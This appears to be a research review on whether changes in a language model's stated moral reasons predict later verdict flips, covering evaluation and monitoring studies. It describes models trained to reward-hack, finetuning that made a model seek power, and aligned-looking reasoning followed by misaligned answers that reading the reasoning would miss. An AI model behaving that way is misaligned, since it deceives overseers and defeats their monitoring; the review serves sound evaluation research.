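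A second set of about 19,000 documents did have the intended effect. They claimed that models that cheat also prefer to judge actions by their consequences, a connection Llama did not seem to make already. After training on these documents and then learning to cheat in the coding training, the model gave consequentialist reasons for moral choices considerably more often, according to the classification by Samway and colleagues. Neither the documents nor the coding training had much effect alone.

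These two experiments suggest that attaching a new reason to a behaviour is easier than replacing an association from pretraining. In related work, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Anthropic, 2026) found that teaching a model the contents of a document on its intended behaviour improves how it generalises from later training.

The failure doesn't necessarily contradict the results for Claude's constitution. Jose and Stastny tested one model in one training environment, and they note that their document training was probably small compared with a commercial model's. They were also trying to make cheating compatible with good behaviour, whereas the documents about the constitution described good behaviour directly. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

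### Rewarding better arguments

If better reasons lead to better judgments, training a model to argue well should improve its verdicts. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with a small Gemma 4 model. They collected 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that each dilemma's two duties could not both be fulfilled. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from each of five ethical perspectives. It then compared its own arguments in pairs, and the training rewarded the ones it judged better.

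The model came to use words of obligation such as "must" and "should" much more often, and "because" and "though" less often. It did not move towards one ethical theory, and it used less Kantian vocabulary than before when it argued as a Kantian. The table shows how its behaviour changed on tests outside the training data.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
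| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sides with whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

On the ambiguous dilemmas in the first row, the model became more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but slightly more likely to accept a questionable premise from the user. A larger model's ratings of the same answers also showed the trained model accepting the user's framing more often. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will use the easiest premise available, which is the one in the prompt. They ran each training set-up only once, so another run might give somewhat different figures.

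This result makes it harder to separate rhetoric from values. An evaluator who classified talk of obligation as deontological might wrongly report that the model had adopted a duty-based moral theory. But dismissing the new language as harmless would be a mistake too, because the training that produced it also changed the model's behaviour in new cases. That change was hard to predict from the content of the arguments.

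Kutasov and colleagues selected or rewrote explanations to fit a particular set of values, while this method rewarded persuasive arguments for whichever theory the model had to defend. The studies also used different models and tests, so we can't be sure that this difference explains the different outcomes. But there is no obvious reason why practice in defending assigned positions should teach a model which position is right.

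### How far alignment training generalises

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to understand misaligned behaviour and anticipate how training will shape its models' alignment. This need suggests that developers cannot yet reliably predict how their training generalises. In *Teaching Claude Why*, the most obvious training data improved the test scores but not the audit results, and good results required careful work on the answers, so the successful cases may not be typical.

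Jose and Stastny cite an OpenAI study by Korbak, Raymond and colleagues (2026), *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, in which the benefits of training on documents about alignment often disappeared after further training or in more realistic tests. Kutasov and colleagues attribute much of Claude 4's misbehaviour to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, which did not prepare it well for working as an agent with tools. A shift in a model's reasons found in a chat test may likewise not carry over to its work as an agent.

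### Interpreting a shift between versions

These experiments support further testing when a model's reasons shift, because training that changes its explanations can also change its actions in very different situations. Beyond the original moral cases, evaluators should test cases where the old and new reasons disagree, tasks in which the model acts instead of giving advice, and instructions that resemble possible training contexts. For example, instructions that mentioned a cybersecurity class brought back behaviour that ordinary tests had missed.

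An evaluator cannot use the experiments to estimate how likely behaviour is to change after a shift in a model's reasons. The experimenters chose the training and then measured its effects, whereas an evaluator sees a difference in explanations without knowing what caused it. The content of the new reasons also does not reliably predict the direction of any change. The documents presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, and Llama came to approve of it, but Llama then behaved worse.

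Unchanged justifications don't prove that a model is safe either. The models trained on insecure code for teaching misbehaved only in a particular context, so they would probably have given normal explanations in ordinary moral conversations.

A developer could test a particular shift more directly. Suppose promise-keeping has fallen from 50% to 41% of the reasons a model gives, while its verdicts have stayed the same. The developer could train three copies of the old version on those shared verdicts, one with the old explanations, one with the new explanations and one with no explanations. If the first two copies disagreed about broken promises that hurt nobody, and disagreed more than copies trained the same way normally do, the change in explanations would be enough to change verdicts in new cases. If all three agreed, the shift would be less worrying, at least for that kind of case. Even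 a clear disagreement would not show whether explanations change before verdicts when a developer updates a real model.

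## Do reasons change before verdicts do?

No published study appears to have tested whether a change in a model's stated moral reasons predicts which of its verdicts will flip later, either across product releases or across checkpoints (the copies of a model that developers save during training). The nearest experiment, by Kaplan, is discouraging because the model's visible reasoning showed no sign of a large change that appeared once he switched the reasoning off. Research on public opinion gives some support for such a link, but people don't change their minds the way developers change models.

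### More often, earlier, or predictive

Reasons might change more often than verdicts or earlier than them, or an early change in reasons might predict which verdicts will flip. These are separate claims, and a shift in reasons is useful as an early signal only if it predicts flips. Madur's results support only the claim that reasons change more often, because he compared two settings of each model and neither setting came first.

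Suppose an evaluator follows 200 cases through three versions of a model. Between versions 1 and 2, the main reason changes in 40 cases and no verdict flips. Between versions 2 and 3, 20 verdicts flip. Reasons have then changed more often than verdicts, and earlier, but the flips could fall in either of these patterns:

| Main reason between versions 1 and 2 | Cases | Flips if reasons predict nothing | Flips if reasons are predictive |
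|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | 40 | 4 (10%) | 12 (30%) |
| Unchanged | 160 | 16 (10%) | 8 (5%) |

If new reasons don't predict changes in verdicts, an evaluator who checks the 40 cases with new reasons will be no better at finding those changes than one who checks 40 cases at random.

Reasons can also seem to change before verdicts only because they are measured more finely. A verdict is either "wrong" or "not wrong", whereas the share of explanations that mention promises can fall by a few percentage points. Choice probability is a fairer comparison because it also changes gradually. In the earlier three-version example, mentions of promises fall before the verdict flips, but not before the margin falls.

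### Predicting flips outside morality

Researchers have looked for signals of this kind in tasks with correct answers. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied questions that an old model answered correctly and its successor got wrong. They compared successive releases of small open models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Their signals included how confident one version was in its answer and how much the two versions' probabilities or internal states differed.

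They first predicted the flips from the new version's confidence alone, then added a signal and checked whether the predictions improved. They scored the predictions by the probability that a randomly chosen flip is ranked above a randomly chosen non-flip, so guessing gives 0.50.

No signal was best for every task or every update. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while differences in probability between the versions helped most often on harder mathematics and programming. Combining several differences rarely beat using the best one alone. The answers that flipped were not always those in which the old model had been least confident, especially in the harder tasks.

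Most of these signals require the new version's output, so they can identify likely flips only at the time of an update. Sheng and Lu did not study moral cases or stated reasons, but their results suggest that a signal that works for one update may fail for the next, and that choice probability will not always be a strong alternative to stated reasons.

One result suggests that a model's style of reasoning may indicate how stable its moral verdicts are. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that QwQ-32B, which often reconsidered its decision with phrases such as "but wait", flipped 26.9% of its verdicts after superficial changes to the story. The other models flipped 12.9% to 21.2%. But they compared a few models on reworded cases, and a model update might have a different effect.

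### Training on increasingly harmful advice

Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 6,000 medical questions with answers. He trained the first copy only on correct answers. For each later copy, he replaced a larger share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones, keeping the questions and the amount of training the same.

He then tested whether the copies would decline resources, access or influence that their task did not require, which had nothing to do with medicine. The test had 30 questions, each in six wordings, and every copy answered them all twice. A separate model classified the answers, and only declining counted as aligned.

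Kaplan also measured the copies' internal states with a method from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026). The method finds a direction in a model's internal activity that separates a trait, such as power-seeking, from its opposite, then measures how far training has moved the model along that direction. The table compares each copy with the one trained only on correct advice. The last row gives each shift as a percentage of the shift in the fully harmful copy.

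| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in aligned answers, reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Change in aligned answers, reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Internal power-seeking reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

With reasoning on, the 75% copy gave 1.2 points fewer aligned answers, a change too small to detect (95% interval −3.2 to +1.4). With reasoning off, it gave 30.4 points fewer, and its internal reading had shifted by 71% of the full amount.

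If stated reasons were an early signal here, the 75% copy's visible reasoning should have looked worse even though its answers looked normal. To check this, Kaplan classified the end of the reasoning behind each answer with the same method used for the answers.

| Harmful share | Reasoning aligned | Answer aligned | Misaligned reasoning, aligned answer | Aligned reasoning, misaligned answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
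| 0% | 97.1% | 96.6% | 4 of 350 | 6 of 350 |
| 75% | 94.8% | 95.1% | 6 of 349 | 5 of 349 |
| 100% | 89.6% | 84.5% | 5 of 335 | 22 of 335 |

The 75% copy's reasoning was aligned 2.3 percentage points less often than the 0% copy's, a difference that chance could easily produce with about 350 answers from each. Reading the reasoning therefore gave no warning. In the fully harmful copy, the more common mismatch was aligned reasoning followed by a misaligned answer. About 52 of its 335 answers were misaligned, and 22 of those followed reasoning that looked aligned, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed about two fifths of the misaligned answers.

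Other training can produce the opposite mismatch. In a study of reward hacking by MacDiarmid and colleagues, cited by Kaplan, 40% to 80% of a model's misaligned responses combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned final answer. Reading the reasoning in those responses would have revealed a problem that wasn't visible in the answers. But the mismatches occurred within single responses, so they don't show that the reasoning changed earlier in training than the answers did.

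Kaplan's experiment did contain an early signal, but it was in the model's answers with reasoning off, not in its reasons. If the five copies in the first table had been successive releases, testing those answers would have detected the change in the 50% copy, two releases before a test with reasoning on first detected it in the 90% copy. The internal readings also moved early, but they were less specific. Training on correct advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, without making the answers less aligned.

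The experiment has several limits as a test of early warning:

- Kaplan trained each copy separately from the same original model, so the table shows increasing doses of harmful data and not one model changing over time.
- The model is small, and he describes the check of its reasoning as exploratory. He had validated the classifier on answers, not on reasoning.
- The labels are coarse. A model might decline extra computing power because its operator has not approved it, and a later version might decline because the task doesn't need it. Both explanations count as aligned, so the labels could not show that the model had reweighted its principles.
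- The training examples contained no reasoning. Kaplan suggests that the training may therefore have changed the model's direct answers more than its behaviour after reasoning.

An update that trains a model on moral explanations, as Anthropic does, might change the visible reasoning sooner. The content of the reasoning also explains only part of what Kaplan found. In a further test of the 75% copy, aligned answers dropped by 23 points without reasoning and by 5 points after some brief reasoning of the model's own. They dropped by 15 points when repeated dots or a repeated sentence replaced that reasoning, although Kaplan is less sure of this result.

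### How quickly values move during training

How useful reasons could be as a warning also depends on how fast verdicts change once training begins to affect them. Bhatia and colleagues, who tracked models' positions but not their reasons, found that one Llama model had nearly finished its move towards neutral answers on immigration after about 9% of a training stage. A developer who saved ten evenly spaced checkpoints would have found the change nearly complete at the first. A study of whether reasons or verdicts change first would need many checkpoints near the start of training.

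The size and speed of a change also depend on the training method. Bhatia and colleagues created 9,453 pairs of answers, each with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it, and trained models to prefer the supporting answer. With one standard algorithm, a Llama model's probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.53. With a second, it rose by 0.15 over about a third of the training stage, and with another, it did not change. Even if reasons changed before verdicts in one training run, the warning might be longer or shorter in the next.

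Frequent checkpoints can show the order in which other changes happen. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), researchers trained models to write insecure code and saved a checkpoint every five steps of a 40-step run. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding skill before they began to misbehave in unrelated conversations. In five of the seven runs where this misbehaviour appeared, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Even a few steps' warning could therefore be valuable. But the coding skill is a poor warning sign, since the training was meant to produce it.

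Internal readings seem to give little warning before a model's answers change. Nghiem and colleagues measured seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking, every ten steps while training four small models. In 20 of 24 harmful runs, their monitor raised an alarm at or before the point where answers became measurably misaligned. Kaplan says the internal and behavioural changes happen at about the same point in training. A model's explanations might still change sooner than its internal readings on these seven traits, but there is no evidence yet that they do.

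### Moral arguments and public opinion

Research on people provides better evidence that reasons can predict later verdicts. Moral argument theory is a proposed explanation for why public opinion on many moral issues moves steadily in one direction. Its premise is that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty can persuade almost anyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity persuade mainly conservatives. An opinion with more support from the first kind of argument should gain ground first among liberals. Conservatives then hear it defended more often, and some change their minds too.

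Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, used this theory to make forecasts. They asked people a moral question, such as whether they favoured the death penalty. Participants then chose from a list the arguments that supported their own opinion and those they expected the other side to use. An opinion's argument advantage is the average, over all the arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, of

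share choosing the argument for the opinion − share choosing it for the opposite opinion

It runs from −1 to 1. The forecast assumes that the log-odds of support change at a rate that depends on this advantage:

log-odds of later support = log-odds of current support + (α + β × advantage) × time

Strimling and colleagues estimated α and β from past surveys. If the last term is 0.2 for an opinion with 50% support, the forecast is 55%.

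They made forecasts for 102 opinions before the next General Social Survey, a large survey of the US population. The pandemic delayed the survey from 2020 to 2021, so they adjusted the forecasts for the extra year. The survey covered 60 of the 102 opinions. The table gives the mean squared error of each forecast, in squared percentage points, so lower is better.

| Forecast | All 60 opinions | Without 14 tied to major events |
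|---|---|---|
| Argument advantage | 29.7 | 15.7 |
| Past trend continues | 29.7 | 18.3 |
| No change | 32.7 | 21.3 |

The forecast from arguments beat the assumption of no change, which was the test Strimling and colleagues had set in advance. However, the typical error fell only from about 5.7 to 5.4 percentage points, and projecting past trends did equally well. The argument forecast got the direction of change right for 68% of the opinions, compared with 60% for trends and 50% for guessing.

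It did better without the 14 opinions connected to the murder of George Floyd or the attack on the US Capitol, but Strimling and colleagues had not planned this comparison. The survey's response rate also dropped from 60% to 17%, so some apparent changes in opinion may reflect a change in who answered.

Arguments were more useful for predicting opinions over longer periods. The method would have predicted 2018 opinions from data up to 2010 with an error of 19.9, compared with 27.8 for extrapolating trends and 44.9 for assuming no change.

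Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) later tested 33 issues in 94 societies. *Global directions of change in moral norms* reports a correlation of 0.63 between an opinion's argument advantage and how fast it had gained support. The clearest exception was equal rights for legal immigrants, which lost support even though arguments about harm, fairness and liberty favoured them. Strimling and colleagues suggest that rising migration may have created concerns that moral arguments do not capture.

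The arguments were measured only recently, but the opinion data go back to the 1980s, so the global test relies on the arguments having stayed much the same. This is also the main limit of the analogy with AI models, because the theory explains how opinions change while the arguments stay fixed, and a reason shift is a change in the arguments a model gives. The causes of change also differ, since people persuade one another, whereas a model's verdicts change between versions because a developer retrains it or alters its settings.

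The theory suggests that an evaluator could use the reasons a single model version gives for its verdicts to predict which verdicts are more likely to change, before the reasons themselves shift. If a developer plans to train the model to pay more attention to harm, for example, a verdict that depends only on a broken promise may be more likely to flip than one that depends on both a broken promise and harm.

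### Explanation shift in conventional models

Engineers already monitor explanations in simpler prediction models, such as those that score loan applications. In the method of Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, an explanation is a list of numbers called Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features of the case:

prediction − average prediction = sum of the features' contributions

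If two predictions differ, at least one input's contribution must differ too, but contributions can change while the distribution of predictions stays the same. Mougan and colleagues give the example of a model that adds two numbers. In the training data, the first number lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. In the new data, the ranges are swapped. The sums are distributed exactly as before, so someone monitoring only the predictions would see no change, but the average contribution of the first number has risen from 0 to 1 and that of the second has fallen from 0 to −1.

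This proves that explanations of this kind can change when predictions do not, but it does not show that the predictions will change later. In this field, "early" can also have the weaker meaning of before engineers can count the errors, even if the model is already making them. Engineers often have to wait for the correct answers to new cases, and a change in explanations may reveal a problem in the meantime.

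Explanation shift also differs in that the data change and the model stays the same, whereas an evaluator comparing versions of a language model changes the model and keeps the cases the same. Shapley values are calculated from the model itself, but a language model's stated reasons do not have to add up to its verdict, so the verdict can flip while the reasons stay the same.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) reports that explanation shift detected changes in input data better than the best alternatives, but leaves open whether it would help with language tasks. In *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) note that Amazon and Google offer tools that track changes in features' contributions to predictions as a possible sign of declining performance.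 They consider it unclear when such changes reliably indicate a decline. The link is at least as uncertain for explanations that a model writes about itself as for these calculated ones.

### How many alarms would be real

Even a fairly good early signal would produce many false alarms if most updates are harmless. In a hypothetical set of 100 updates, 10 change a model's values in a way that will later flip verdicts. If a monitor of stated reasons caught 7 of those but also flagged 18 of the other 90, 18 of its 25 alarms would be false.

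| | Values change | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| No alarm | 3 | 72 | 75 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Only 7 of the 25 alarms are real. An alarm raises the probability of a change in values from 10% to 28%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to 4%. But if a developer delayed every flagged release, nearly three out of four delays would be unnecessary.

Halving the false alarms would help more than catching every real change. If the monitor caught all 10 real changes but still flagged 18 harmless updates, 36% of its alarms would be real. If it still caught 7 but flagged only 9 harmless updates, 44% would be. This share also depends on how common real changes are. If only 2 in every 100 updates involved a real change, about 7% of alarms would be real at the original detection and false-alarm rates.

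An evaluator who tests the share of each principle separately can easily reach a false-alarm rate of 18 in 90, or 20%, by accident. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 20% with four or five principles and 40% with ten. A stricter threshold for each principle would reduce this chance but would miss more real changes.

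Nghiem and colleagues' monitor of internal states had much lower error rates, missing 1.8% of the misaligned checkpoints and flagging 2.0% of the safe ones. At those rates, about 85% of alarms would be real even if only 10% of checkpoints were misaligned, compared with 46% in their tests. But the monitor detects misalignment that is already present, which is easier than predicting it, and they warn that it may need recalibration for a different model or training method.

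They also found that the size of an internal change can be misleading. Two training runs of a Llama model had almost the same overall shift, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. The runs differed in the mix of traits that had changed. An alarm that tracks stated reasons should likewise report which reasons changed as well as how much.

### Confirming an alarm with paired cases

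After an alarm, the evaluator can test whether the consideration that changed in the explanations also changed in how much it affects verdicts. Suppose the new version mentions promise-keeping less often. The evaluator can use two cases in which a woman goes to a concert instead of helping a friend move house. In one, she had told him she might help, and in the other, she had promised to.

Suppose the weight of the promise has fallen from 4.2 to 2.4, as in the earlier example of a falling choice probability. If each version answers each case 60 times, this fall of 1.8 has a standard error of about 0.75, so a single pair would provide moderate evidence. Ten pairs would reduce the standard error to about 0.24 if the promise had the same effect in all of them. In practice the evaluator should allow for its effect varying between pairs. Some pairs should test a different consideration, such as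 harm, to check whether the new version has only become less decisive overall. Even a confirmed fall in weight does not guarantee that more verdicts will flip, because the next update may reverse it.

Paired cases would make the alarms in the false-alarm example much more reliable. Suppose they confirm 6 of the 7 real alarms and 1 of the 18 false ones. Then 6 of the 7 confirmed alarms, or 86%, are real, compared with 28% of the original alarms. The combined procedure still misses 4 of the 10 changes in values, 3 that raised no alarm and 1 that the paired cases failed to confirm.

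The evaluator could also run paired cases on all 100 updates and ignore the explanations. With the same error rates, this would find between 8 and 9 of the 10 changes and produce 5 false alarms. Tracking reasons first means running paired cases on only 25 updates, but it misses more changes. If paired cases take little effort to run, it may be better to use stated reasons to choose which considerations to test.

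### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would measure reasons, verdicts and choice probabilities on the same cases at successive checkpoints, then test whether a change in the reasons helps to predict later flips. It could work as follows:

1. Train several copies of a model. Some runs should use harmless data and others should use data intended to change how the model weighs moral considerations. Both groups should include runs with and without explanations in the training data, since Kaplan's training examples had no reasoning.
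2. Save checkpoints throughout each run, with most of them near the start, where Bhatia and colleagues found the fastest changes.
3. Give every checkpoint the same 500 moral cases, with 20 answers to each. Run the test with reasoning on and off, and repeat it on some unchanged checkpoints to find the noise floor.
4. Have people or a fixed judge model classify the reasons without knowing which checkpoint they came from.
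5. At each checkpoint, take the cases whose verdicts have not yet flipped and predict which will flip by the next one.

With ten checkpoints, this comes to 200,000 answers per training run, not counting the repeats. The prediction could use the formula

log-odds of a flip = a + b × margin + c × change in margin + d × change in reasons

where the changes are those since the previous checkpoint, and the margin comes from the choice probabilities. The researchers would fit the formula once without the last term and once with it, then compare how well the two versions predict flips in training runs that they had not used for fitting. This is similar to Sheng and Lu's test, except that it predicts flips at a later checkpoint.

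The comparison matters because reasons could predict flips without adding to what choice probabilities already predict. Suppose the probabilities alone score 0.75 on Sheng and Lu's measure, where 0.50 is guessing, and reasons alone score 0.65. If the two together still score 0.75, the reasons add nothing. If the combined score rises to 0.82 in new training runs, the reasons do help predict which verdicts will flip.

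The study would need enough flips to tell these results apart. If 50 of the 500 cases flip, a score of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.04, so one checkpoint in one run would not be enough to reliably detect a small improvement. Changes within a run are also related because they come from the same training, so adding training runs would help more than asking the same model more questions.

The researchers should fix the categories of reasons, the threshold for an alarm and the required lead time before seeing the results. They should also report how many harmless runs raise an alarm, to replace the invented false-alarm figures with measured ones. A lead of one checkpoint might be enough for a developer who can stop training, but outsiders would need a lead of one release.

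Outsiders could run a smaller version of the study on three successive releases. They would record reasons and choice probabilities for the first two, publish a list of the verdicts they expect to flip, and check the list against the third when it comes out. One series would provide only one set of changes, so they would need to repeat the test across several model families before drawing a general conclusion.
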